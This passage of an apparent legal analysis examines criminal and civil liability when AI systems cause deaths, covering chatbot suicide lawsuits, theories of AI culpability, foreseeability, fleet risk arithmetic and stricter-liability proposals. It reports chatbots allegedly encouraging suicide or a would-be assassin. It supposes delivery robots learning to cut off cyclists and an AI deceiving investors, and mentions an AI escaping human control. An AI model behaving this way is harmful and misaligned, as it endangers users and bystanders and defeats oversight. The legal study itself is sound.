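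Laws aimed specifically at suicide have the same problems. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses a civil suit in which the family of Zane Shamblin, 23, accuses OpenAI of doing so. It is hard to prove that a company did this deliberately if it told its model not to encourage self-harm. The equivalent offence in England and Wales also requires intent.

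The First Amendment would probably not stop a manslaughter prosecution based on facts like Carter's. The Massachusetts court held that it did not protect her words, because she used them to commit the crime. But the court limited its ruling to reckless pressure that overcomes a person's will to live, and distinguished this from supporting a dying adult who has already decided to end their life. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it, which can include giving instructions. Under that approach, a chatbot's practical information would receive less protection than its expressions of approval, even if the approval did more harm.

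### What would turn negligence into recklessness?

The difference would depend mainly on what people at the company knew. The table shows how a chatbot company's records might affect a case if prosecutors could also prove causation and attribute the fault to the company.

| What the records show | Fault they would support |
|---|---|
| The company tested long conversations about suicide thoroughly and found no problem | Possibly none |
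| It tested only short conversations, although many users have long ones | Ordinary negligence, or criminal negligence if the omission was gross |
| Employees warned in general terms that users might become too attached | Ordinary negligence, and weak evidence of recklessness |
| Tests showed that safeguards often failed with suicidal users, and a senior manager who had read the results released the model unchanged | Recklessness |
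| An employee read a credible report that a particular user was about to kill someone, and left the account open | Recklessness, if the company had a duty to act |

The warnings in Garcia's case were mostly general. Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies, and its researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway held that Garcia's allegations, if true, could show that Google actually knew the product was defective. That was enough for a civil claim of aiding and abetting, but a company can know that users may mistake a chatbot for a person without knowing that one of them is likely to die.

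The Raines' allegation that OpenAI employees overrode advice to delay GPT-4o could be more serious, depending on what the advice was. A tester's request for another week to finish the work would help to prove negligence, while a tester's written warning that the model was helping simulated users plan suicides would help to prove recklessness and could also support punitive damages.

Reports from users can be stronger still, because they identify a person in danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says she reported a ChatGPT user to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. He was later arrested over bomb threats and an assault. If he had killed her, a prosecutor could have asked who read the report and why they did nothing. TechObserver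 describes another suit, in which a user alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025.

Without a report like this, companies can reasonably argue that the harm was not foreseeable. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is weaker for suicide, because OpenAI can foresee the danger even if it cannot identify the victim. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote, so OpenAI can also use this figure to argue that ChatGPT did not cause a particular death.

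The company could also argue that the risk was justified. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide might cut off people who have told nobody else, so replacing an instruction to refuse with an instruction to listen was not obviously reckless. This defence would be much stronger if OpenAI had consulted clinicians and tested both approaches than if, as the Raines allege, it made the change to keep people using the product.

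A company's knowledge also changes over time. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post came more than four months after Adam's death, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew while he was alive. But if the same failure contributed to a later death, OpenAI, like Boeing after the first 737 MAX crash, would find it harder to claim that it did not know of the problem.

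## Whose state of mind counts when an AI system causes a death

A prosecutor investigating a chatbot company would look for someone there who knew about the danger. There may be no such person, because a system that learns its own behaviour can kill in a way that none of its developers expected. Legal scholars disagree about what a court should do in that case. Some would look for fault in the people who built or released the system, some have considered convicting the system itself, and others would judge what the system did without considering anyone's state of mind.

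Suppose a company, Marlow, runs delivery robots in cycle lanes. Each weighs 150 kilograms and can travel at 15 miles per hour. The robots have learned from their journeys that cyclists usually brake when a robot pulls out in front of them, which saves the robot a few seconds. Nobody at Marlow programmed this or has noticed it. One evening a robot pulls out from behind a parked van, and a cyclist who cannot stop in time hits it and dies.

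Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system under the current law of England and Wales because it has no legal personality, according to the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). If no person or company is liable either, there is a "liability gap". The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a similar "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody can fairly blame a manufacturer for machine behaviour that the manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

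The Law Commission is less worried, because people can also cause harm without being liable for it. A careful human courier could also have killed the cyclist without committing a crime. The gap matters only if using a robot lets a blameworthy person escape liability.

### Hallevy's three models

The Israeli criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways of attributing an AI system's crimes, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018).

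Under Hallevy's first model, the AI is an innocent instrument, like a dog whose owner orders it to attack somebody. The owner is guilty, and the dog is an "innocent agent" because it cannot form a guilty state of mind. If a Marlow engineer with a grudge reprogrammed the robot to hit a particular cyclist, he would be a murderer using the robot as his weapon. But the model does not identify who is guilty in the original example, since nobody wanted the robot to hit anyone.

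AI systems can also use people as innocent agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Suppose Marlow's scheduling software pays a stranger to move a barrier that closes off a cycle lane, and a robot then kills a cyclist there. If the stranger reasonably believed that the lane was ready to reopen, he is innocent, and there may be no guilty person directing him. Krook would base hired workers' liability largely on what they knew.

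Hallevy's second model extends a rule about accomplices to programmers and users whose AI system commits an offence they did not plan. Under that rule, which applies in some American states, a person who helps with one crime can also be guilty of another crime that was its "natural and probable consequence".

His example is a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that supposedly identified a worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a machine. Industrial robots of that time did not assess threats, and the story appears to be an embellished version of a death at a Kawasaki plant in 1981, when a worker entered a robot's enclosure without fully switching off the robot.

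The accomplice rule normally requires a person to know that some crime is under way, and delivering groceries is not a crime. So Marlow's programmers could be guilty only of an offence based on what a reasonable person would have realised, such as criminally negligent homicide. Prosecutors can already bring that charge without Hallevy's model if the carelessness was gross.

Under Hallevy's third model, the AI itself is guilty. It is fairly easy to say that the robot performed the prohibited act, but much harder to find that it had a guilty state of mind. Hallevy therefore starts with offences that do not require one, such as speeding. On this view, a robot could be guilty of speeding in the cycle lane, but that would not make it guilty of homicide.

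An English case shows why it matters that an AI system lacks a guilty state of mind. Before Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow into the grounds of a royal residence in 2021, he told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who had written this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. In an earlier case, judges thought that saying "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill someone's wife would suffice. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime. The judge who sentenced Chail did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

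### Punishing the robot

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch rejected the idea of convicting AI systems after making a careful case for it. They were concerned with what they called "hard AI crime", in which a system does something that would be criminal if a person did it, and nobody can trace the act to a guilty human.

Some scholars have argued that punishing an AI could have benefits even if it feels nothing. Losing a valuable system might make its owners and developers more careful, and a conviction would publicly condemn what happened to the victim. The usual objection is that software has no mind to blame, but courts already convict companies, which have no minds of their own. The law could similarly attribute a human's state of mind to the AI, or create offences that do not require one.

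Abbott and Sarch still concluded that the costs would be too high. Convicting AI would require radical legal changes, might lead to AI systems acquiring rights, and could let people shift blame onto machines. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law for humans, such as new offences of carelessly designing, testing or operating AI, along with wider civil liability. They also considered requiring a named person to be responsible for a system. (Britain's new law on self-driving vehicles has a narrower version of this, in which a nominated individual answers for a company's safety information.)

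The delivery robot example supports their conclusion. A court would first have to decide whether the defendant was the machine that hit the cyclist or the software that every Marlow robot runs. If it was the software, Marlow would probably have replaced that version long before the trial. If the sentence was to take the robots off the road, a regulator could do that within weeks, as California did with Cruise's cars, without deciding whether software can be guilty. If the sentence was a fine, someone else would have to provide the money.

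Giving AI systems legal personality would remove one obstacle. The Law Commission calls this option "perhaps radical" in its paper. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, it could fill liability gaps and might encourage innovation. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission doubts any current system is advanced enough, but expects the option to receive more attention if the technology progresses quickly.

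A newer argument is that legal personality would not achieve much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which the economist Shruti Rajagopalan calls it neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. If the robot became a legal person, someone would still have to answer for it in court. If that person worked for Marlow, prosecutors would face the same problem as before.

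### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare an AI program to an agent that acts on someone's behalf and creates risks but has no intentions. They would not look for the program's state of mind, and they argue that the people and companies that use it should be responsible when those risks lead to harm.

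They suggest two methods that courts already use elsewhere. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to judge the people who design, maintain and use it by an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only if they acted recklessly or knowingly.

They argue that subjective tests exist mainly to protect human freedom. If a person could be punished for an innocent mistake, he might be afraid to speak or act at all. Current AI programs have no freedom to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear, so this reason does not apply to them.

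Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. That principle helps the cyclist's family. If a human courier had carelessly pulled out in a van, his employer would normally have had to pay damages for the death. Marlow should not be better off because it used a robot instead.

The approach is less convincing for homicide. Marlow could foresee that a robot in a cycle lane might kill a cyclist, so presuming that the robot intended every foreseeable consequence would turn an accident into a deliberate killing. A reasonable care standard would avoid that result, but it would make ordinary negligence enough for a homicide conviction. Britain allows this for careless drivers, but most American homicide law requires more than ordinary negligence. The argument about freedom also fails when the defendant is an engineer, because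 she can go to prison and may be afraid to build something useful. Ayres and Balkin apply their theory in detail only to defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, and discusses wrongful death claims against a chatbot company. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the paper separates the question of whether an AI is a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court could therefore treat an AI's conduct as intentional and still hold only its developer or user liable.

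This could help the cyclist's family answer a claim that the robot had malfunctioned. If the logs showed it pulling out in front of cyclists hundreds of times to save a few seconds, a court could reasonably call that a strategy. But the strategy was to make cyclists brake, not to kill them. Calling the robot's behavior intentional would also not show that anyone at Marlow knew about it, which a charge of recklessness would require.

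### What a developer can foresee

Marlow's lawyers would say that nobody could have predicted what the robots learned. The Law Commission considers a similar defence, using the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot was built to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Nobody knows whether it misclassified the infant as rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

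In a negligence claim, the developers could not avoid liability simply because the mechanism behind the harm was not understood. The claimant has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if very unlikely. A robot moving around a home could obviously injure a child, just as a heavy robot sharing a lane with bicycles could injure a cyclist.

The difficulty is that nearly every injury caused by an AI system then becomes foreseeable. As the Law Commission puts it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected." Foreseeability would rule out few claims, and most cases would depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions. That seems sensible, because a company can test a robot around cyclists and limit its speed without knowing exactly how it might go wrong.

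Developers can sometimes foresee more than the general type of harm. In 2018, Kingston warned that an automated car would not slow down near a school, where children might run out from behind parked cars, unless someone programmed it to. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl in Santa Monica in much the same circumstances. Nobody has established that the car was going too fast, but the company could hardly claim that this kind of accident was unforeseeable.

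Foreseeability is not enough to prove recklessness and, as with chatbots, neither is a general awareness of danger. Everyone at Marlow knows that a robot could hit a cyclist, just as every motorist knows that cars kill people. A test report stating that robots pull out in front of cyclists when they are running late would be much better evidence, because it would describe a specific danger that Marlow could remove.

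The Law Commission's example of a criminal case has a similar problem. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements bring in more money. No employee reads the messages. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew a statement was false or unreasonably took a known risk of false statements. If the company had good reason to think such behaviour was very unlikely, it might not be guilty of anything.

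Requiring conscious disregard of a risk gives a company a reason not to look closely, because a manager who never reads its robots' logs cannot consciously disregard what is in them. Criminal negligence partly solves this problem because it covers people who should have noticed a danger, but only if their failure to notice it was gross.

Several companies may also have contributed to the robot. One might have developed its basic AI model, another collected the training data, and a third adapted the software for deliveries. The model's developer may not know that anyone is using the model near bicycles, and Marlow may not know how it was trained. A family can sue all of these companies, but a prosecutor cannot combine small faults at different firms into one gross fault.

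### The decision to release

New York's *Cabrera* ruling offers a useful test for the release of an AI system. It requires blameworthy conduct that creates or increases a risk, as well as a failure to perceive that risk. Releasing the robots created a risk to cyclists, but creating a risk is not blameworthy in itself, since driving a van does the same. If Marlow tested the robots thoroughly and the tests did not reveal the dangerous behavior, its managers failed to perceive a risk without doing anything seriously wrong.

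Suppose instead that a manager cancelled the tests with cyclists to meet a launch date. She still did not know what the robots would learn, so she was probably not reckless about that danger. But she chose to put heavy robots among cyclists without finding out how the robots would behave. A jury could call that a gross departure from reasonable care. Cancelling the tests is also the kind of extra blameworthy act that was missing when Brett Cabrera misjudged a bend.

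Failing to perceive a risk is harder to excuse in a manager than in a driver. A driver may have a second or two to notice a cyclist, while Marlow had months to consider what could go wrong and could have paid experts to help. But several people usually share a decision to release a product, and each may reasonably rely on what the others say. Corporate attribution rules determine whether their separate failings count against the company.

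Marlow may also learn more after the launch, as Boeing did after the first 737 MAX crash. If a manager reads complaints that robots keep pulling out in front of cyclists, each day she leaves the software unchanged is a new decision. Because Marlow can update or stop the robots remotely, it would be harder for Marlow than for a traditional carmaker to argue that a recall takes time.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. If Marlow could have made its robots obey the rules on giving way but chose to reward only speed, prosecutors would have a human decision to examine, even though the robots found their own ways to save time.

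### Knowing that someone will die

A company may be unable to predict how its vehicles will kill people but still have a good idea how many they will kill. Suppose human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate, and a fleet of driverless taxis is 80% safer. The fleet will cause an average of 0.24 deaths per 100 million miles, or 2.4 over a billion miles. If the deaths are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one is

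1 − e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

| Miles driven | Expected deaths, human drivers | Expected deaths, driverless fleet | Chance that the fleet kills at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 0.24% |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1 billion | 12 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 3 billion | 36 | 7.2 | 99.9% |

(Cars that share software might not have independent accidents. One flaw could kill several people before anyone fixed it, which would make the chance of at least one death lower for the same average.)

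Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is practically certain that his conduct will cause a death acts knowingly, and a knowing killing is murder. A 99.9% chance of a death amounts to practical certainty, though a 91% chance may not. Read literally, the Code seems to make any chief executive guilty of murder if he understands this table and keeps the fleet running for three billion miles.

Practical certainty that a fleet will kill someone cannot be enough to make a company guilty, because guilt would then depend on the company's size. If 1,000 firms each ran a thousandth of the billion-mile fleet, each would have a 0.24% chance of killing anyone, yet the same cars would drive the same miles and kill the same number of people. A taxi company with human drivers would also reach practical certainty after fewer miles than one with safer driverless cars.

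In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes individualised knowledge, such as a driver's knowledge that he is about to run over the man in front of him, from statistical knowledge that a large or repeated activity will eventually kill somebody. A company that builds a skyscraper may be nearly certain that a worker will die, but people do not think it knowingly killed him. Simons argues that the law has good reason to treat individualised knowledge as more serious.

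The American Law Institute takes a similar approach to civil claims. In a comment in its current restatement of tort law, it suggests that knowing harm is nearly certain should count as intent only when the harm threatens a particular person or someone in a small group in a limited area. The taxi company has no such knowledge, because its victim could be anyone on the road during a billion miles of driving.

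If statistical knowledge is not enough for murder, prosecutors could try to prove recklessness. Most of the elements would be easy to show. The company knows the risk because it has calculated it, and a 91% chance of a death is substantial if a court considers the fleet as a whole. The company's defence therefore depends on whether the risk was unjustifiable.

The company has a good justification if its taxis replace human drivers, because expected deaths fall from 12 to 2.4. Saving lives on balance does not excuse every killing, since a surgeon who killed one patient to give his organs to five others would still be a murderer. But the taxi company does not use anyone's death to save other people. If the improvement in safety is spread evenly, it also lowers everyone's risk on the road in advance, including the risk to the person who later dies.

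The justification is weaker if many passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. If only a fifth of the billion miles replaced human driving, the fleet would prevent 2.4 deaths and cause 2.4, saving no lives on balance. The company could still cite convenience, as ordinary motorists do, but could not claim to be making the roads safer.

### A known fault that nobody fixes

Now suppose the company's engineers discover that the software sometimes loses track of cyclists at dusk. They estimate that this causes a quarter of the expected deaths, or 0.6 per billion miles. A tested fix is ready and would cost $200,000 to install. A senior manager reads their report but postpones the fix for a year because installing it would delay the launch in another city. The fleet drives a billion miles during that year.

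The chance that the fault kills at least one person that year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. If each death is a loss of $10 million, Judge Hand's formula gives

B = $200,000

P × L = 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million.

Even if delaying the launch cost another $1 million, the burden would be only a fifth of the expected harm. In Ford's 1973 analysis of fuel leaks, by contrast, the precaution cost more than the harm it would have prevented.

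The fleet is still 80% safer than human drivers, which justifies running the taxis but no longer excuses the manager, because she could have run them without the fault. With the fix, they would have caused 1.8 deaths on average and been 85% safer than human drivers.

If a cyclist dies because of the fault, the manager has consciously disregarded a specific danger for a poor reason, which is good evidence of recklessness and could support a manslaughter charge. Prosecutors would have to show that this fault caused the death, since three quarters of the expected deaths have other causes. The car's logs might show whether it lost track of the cyclist. Murder would be harder to prove, though the Code allows that charge if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life.

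Her reason for waiting matters as much as the cost. If the fix had not been tested, waiting might have been safer, because a rushed update could introduce a worse fault into every car at once.

Even then, she would not know whom the fault would kill. Suppose a remote worker sees on live video that one of the cars has lost track of a cyclist directly ahead. He has time to stop the car but deliberately restarts it, practically certain that it will kill the cyclist. He has individualised knowledge, and if the cyclist dies he could be guilty of murder, however many lives the rest of the fleet has saved.

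## Proposals for stricter liability, and whether it would save lives

Marlow, the fictional company whose delivery robot killed a cyclist, could escape prosecution because nobody there had noticed what its robots had learned. The cyclist's family might also struggle to prove negligence. Several proposals would make such companies pay or face punishment more often. The table lists them from mildest to strictest.

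| Proposal | Who would pay or be punished | For what | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | AI companies, through a levy | Harm that victims cannot realistically sue over | That an AI system caused the harm |
| A human driver's duty of care | The manufacturer | Driving that would be negligent in a person | What the car did, and that it caused the harm |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer or software developer | Harm from a defective product | A defect and causation, though courts sometimes presume them |
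| Strict liability with punitive damages | The AI developer | The harm, plus a sum for the larger disaster it risked | Causation, and a link to the larger risk |
| An offence of reckless release | The company and its executives | Releasing a system despite a known danger | Recklessness, beyond reasonable doubt |

### Compensation funds

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose "AI guarantee schemes", partly modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a bank fails. The schemes, funded at least partly by AI companies, would pay victims whose claims might fail because the harm was unforeseeable, or whose cases would cost too much to pursue. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer these schemes to a general rule of strict liability, which they think would inhibit innovation and only sidestep the problem of foreseeability.

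The United States has run a similar fund for people injured by vaccines since 1988. Congress created it after lawsuits had led some manufacturers to stop making vaccines. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The family of someone who dies from a vaccine injury receives $250,000 without having to prove that anyone was at fault.

A fund would pay the cyclist's family without a long trial. But if every robot company paid the same levy, Marlow would save no money by making its robots safer. Charging companies according to their accident records would restore some of the incentive to improve safety.

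### A human driver's duty of care

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman call for a statute creating a legal fiction, the "computer driver", so that courts could judge driving software much as they judge people. If a court found that the car had driven less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances, the manufacturer would owe damages.

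The victim's lawyers could win by showing that the car ran a red light, without finding the flaw in its code. Koopman's blog post *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) explains that product liability would still exist but no longer be the only remedy for everyday crashes. The fiction would also leave these cases to the states, which regulate drivers, rather than to the federal government, which regulates vehicle equipment.

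In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose additional rules for cars that hand control back to a person. During part of the handover, a court could not find the person negligent for failing to prevent a crash. Without this protection, a manufacturer might avoid paying by blaming a driver who barely had time to look up.

Under this standard, a court would probably find the Cruise car in San Francisco negligent for speeding up while the woman was crossing and for driving on after hitting her, but not for braking late.

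Ryan Abbott, who with Alexander Sarch argued against convicting AI systems, prefers negligence to strict liability when a machine replaces a person. In his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), he argues that negligence, the milder rule, would encourage companies to automate tasks that machines do more safely. Once machines were reliably safer, courts would judge people by the machines' standard. A human driver could then be negligent for hitting a pedestrian whom no human could have avoided, if a computer would have stopped in time. That would be close to strict liability for human drivers and give people a reason to let the computer drive.

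### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. As under other product liability law, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

The directive would make this easier for the cyclist's family. A court could order Marlow to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume that the robot was defective if Marlow refused. If the technology was so complex that the family would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation, the court would presume whichever they had shown to be likely. The court would also consider the robot's ability to keep learning after it was sold.

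Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can withdraw this defence for some products. The defence would probably not help Marlow if its logs recorded robots repeatedly pulling out in front of cyclists.

The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have applied to careless users of AI as well as to developers. If a victim proved that a defendant was at fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. National laws still decide such claims. Neither proposal dealt with crime, and Gless and Ligeti note in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* (2023) that the EU's other plans for automated driving did not cover criminal liability either.

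### Strict liability and near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is concerned about much larger disasters. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) introduces him as a specialist in climate change law, and he treats dangerous AI rather like pollution, as a harm that a company imposes on other people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities that are already subject to strict liability.

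Strict liability alone does not work if the harm is too large for the company to pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil) therefore proposes charging companies part of the cost of a possible catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages for smaller accidents for which courts can award compensation.

Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion, including its insurance. Its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so the expected harm is

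$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.

But the developer would lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is

$10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million.

The remaining $999 million is a risk to everyone else that ordinary damages do not make the developer consider. Now suppose the same weakness has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of harm. To make the developer bear the rest of the risk, a court would add punitive damages of

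$999 million ÷ 0.2 = about $5 billion

whenever the smaller accident happened.

| | Expected harm | Expected payment, ordinary damages | Expected payment under Weil's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | $2 million | $2 million | $1,001 million |
| Catastrophe | $1,000 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total | $1,002 million | $3 million | $1,002 million |

A $100 million precaution that halved both risks would prevent $501 million of expected harm. It would save the developer only $1.5 million under ordinary damages, so a developer interested only in profit would not take it. Under Weil's proposal, it would save the developer $501 million.

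The same arithmetic shows how the scheme could go wrong. Suppose the developer could spend $1 million on a filter that prevents the smaller accident but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Its expected payments would fall from about $1 billion to $1 million, while the danger to everyone else would barely fall. In a reply in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate warning signs in this way. He would base the punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so a court would add little or nothing if the best way to prevent the accident would not also reduce the larger danger.

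The smaller accident also has to be fairly likely. If its chance were 1% instead of 20%, the punitive damages would have to be about $100 billion, ten times what the developer could pay. Compulsory insurance would help, and Harvard College (2026) lists it as part of Weil's current framework, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. But Weil concedes that liability may not deter developers enough if a disaster is unlikely to come with near misses. He warns in his essay for Noema that an AI system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. According to an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a court also could not sensibly make a company that speeds up the race to build AI pay for its rivals' accidents.

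Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were one in a million, the right punitive award would be about $50 million, not $5 billion. Experts' estimates of the chance could easily differ by that factor of 100. US Supreme Court precedent is another obstacle. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court overturned punitive damages 500 times as large as the victim's loss, the same ratio as in the example, and in 2003 it indicated that awards of ten times the loss or more would rarely be constitutional.

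Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies to three critics who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. His best argument is that developers know more than regulators about which precautions will work, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. But the argument holds only if courts can estimate the risk reasonably well, which seems least likely for the disasters that worry him most.

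His proposal matters less for ordinary fatal accidents, because a large company can usually pay the damages. The cyclist's family would benefit mainly from its strict liability rule, but it is unclear whether a delivery robot is dangerous enough for that rule to apply.

### Criminal liability for executives

Prosecutors can already charge an executive whose recklessness kills someone, but they must prove that the executive's decision caused the death. Legislators could instead make it a crime to release a system recklessly, whether or not anyone dies. This would resemble the endangerment charge that Rafaela Vasquez pleaded guilty to, and would make punishment depend less on luck.

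Britain created a similar offence for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if the manager knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Prosecutors must prove that the decision caused the failure, and nobody appears to have been convicted since the offence took effect in 2016. An offence of reckless release could be just as hard to use, because an executive can usually point to colleagues who approved the decision.

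American food law is much stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the contamination, not that he intended it or knew about it. His fine was $250. A rule like this gives executives a strong reason to find out what their staff are doing, but a long prison sentence would be hard to justify without proof of fault.

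State laws on frontier AI do not go nearly this far. California's, which took effect in January 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers that fail to publish or follow a safety plan, fail to report serious incidents, or make false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so it has little bearing on accidents with a single victim, such as a robot hitting a cyclist.

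New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

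Neither state makes it a crime to release a dangerous model. A California developer that lied about a lethal risk would face a civil penalty under this law, whereas a company's managers could go to prison under Britain's candour offences for self-driving vehicles.

### What no-fault insurance shows about deterrence

Stricter liability would save lives only if it made people or companies more careful. The best evidence comes from "no-fault" car insurance, which 16 American states had adopted by 1975. Under no-fault, each injured driver's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages, and victims with less serious injuries cannot sue. If liability makes drivers more careful, deaths should rise when a state restricts lawsuits.

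Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied every state and tried to allow for the possibility that states with more accidents were more likely to choose no-fault. Most states that adopted no-fault had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier researchers could not tell which change had mattered. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, therefore compared no-fault states with others that had compulsory insurance but still allowed lawsuits.

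Ghazal's *Three Essays on Insurance* (2008) examined Canada and reviewed earlier studies, including a 2001 study by David Loughran that found no effect. It also reviewed Ian McEwin's study of New Zealand, which had abolished injury lawsuits.

| Study | Places and years | Change in road deaths under no-fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cummins and colleagues | All US states, 1968–94 | Up by about 7%, or 13–14%, depending on how they measured no-fault |
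| Cohen and Dehejia | 50 states and Washington, DC, 1970–98 | Up by about 6% |
| Loughran | 16 states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976, compared with other states | No significant change |
| Ghazal | Seven Canadian provinces, about 30 years | Up by about 5% |
| McEwin | New Zealand and Australia, 1970–81 | Up by 16% |

An increase of 6% would mean about 60 more deaths a year in a state that would otherwise have 1,000. Ghazal's results also varied as the theory predicts. Deaths rose by 6.3% in Quebec and Manitoba, which do not allow injury lawsuits, and by 4.1% in Saskatchewan, where people with large losses could still sue. In Ontario, where people could sue over serious injuries, deaths did not change significantly.

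The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the result depends heavily on the statistical method. Knowledge at Wharton, describing an earlier version of the Cummins study, reports that the death rate was about 15% lower in no-fault states than in the others. An increase under no-fault appeared only after the researchers adjusted for speeding, alcohol, rural roads and other differences. Earlier studies also conflicted. In 1982 Elisabeth Landes found that no-fault led to more deaths, but when Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis in 1986 with more years of data, they found no increase.

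Deaths can rise even in states that still let families sue over them, probably because the same carelessness causes both minor crashes and deaths, and minor crashes are much more common. A driver who worries less about being sued for a minor injury may pay less attention to the road, and occasionally kill someone as a result.

Liability probably prevents some road deaths, but not many. Drivers already have a good reason to avoid crashes, because they could die in them, and their insurers pay most of the damages. An executive at a robot company is in no danger from its robots and has months to weigh the cost of a lawsuit, so liability might affect companies more than drivers. The studies of no-fault did not test this.

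The evidence on no-fault car insurance is a reason for caution about compensation funds, because a fund that replaced lawsuits would be similar to no-fault insurance for AI companies. Cummins and colleagues suggested keeping no-fault but charging bad drivers much higher premiums, which supports basing each company's levy for the fund on its safety record.

Weil's insurance requirement could have a similar weakness. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that when the share of uninsured drivers fell by one percentage point, traffic deaths rose by about 2%, apparently because people drive less carefully once an insurer will pay. An insurer could reduce this problem by inspecting AI developers and charging the riskier ones more.

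### Heavier criminal penalties

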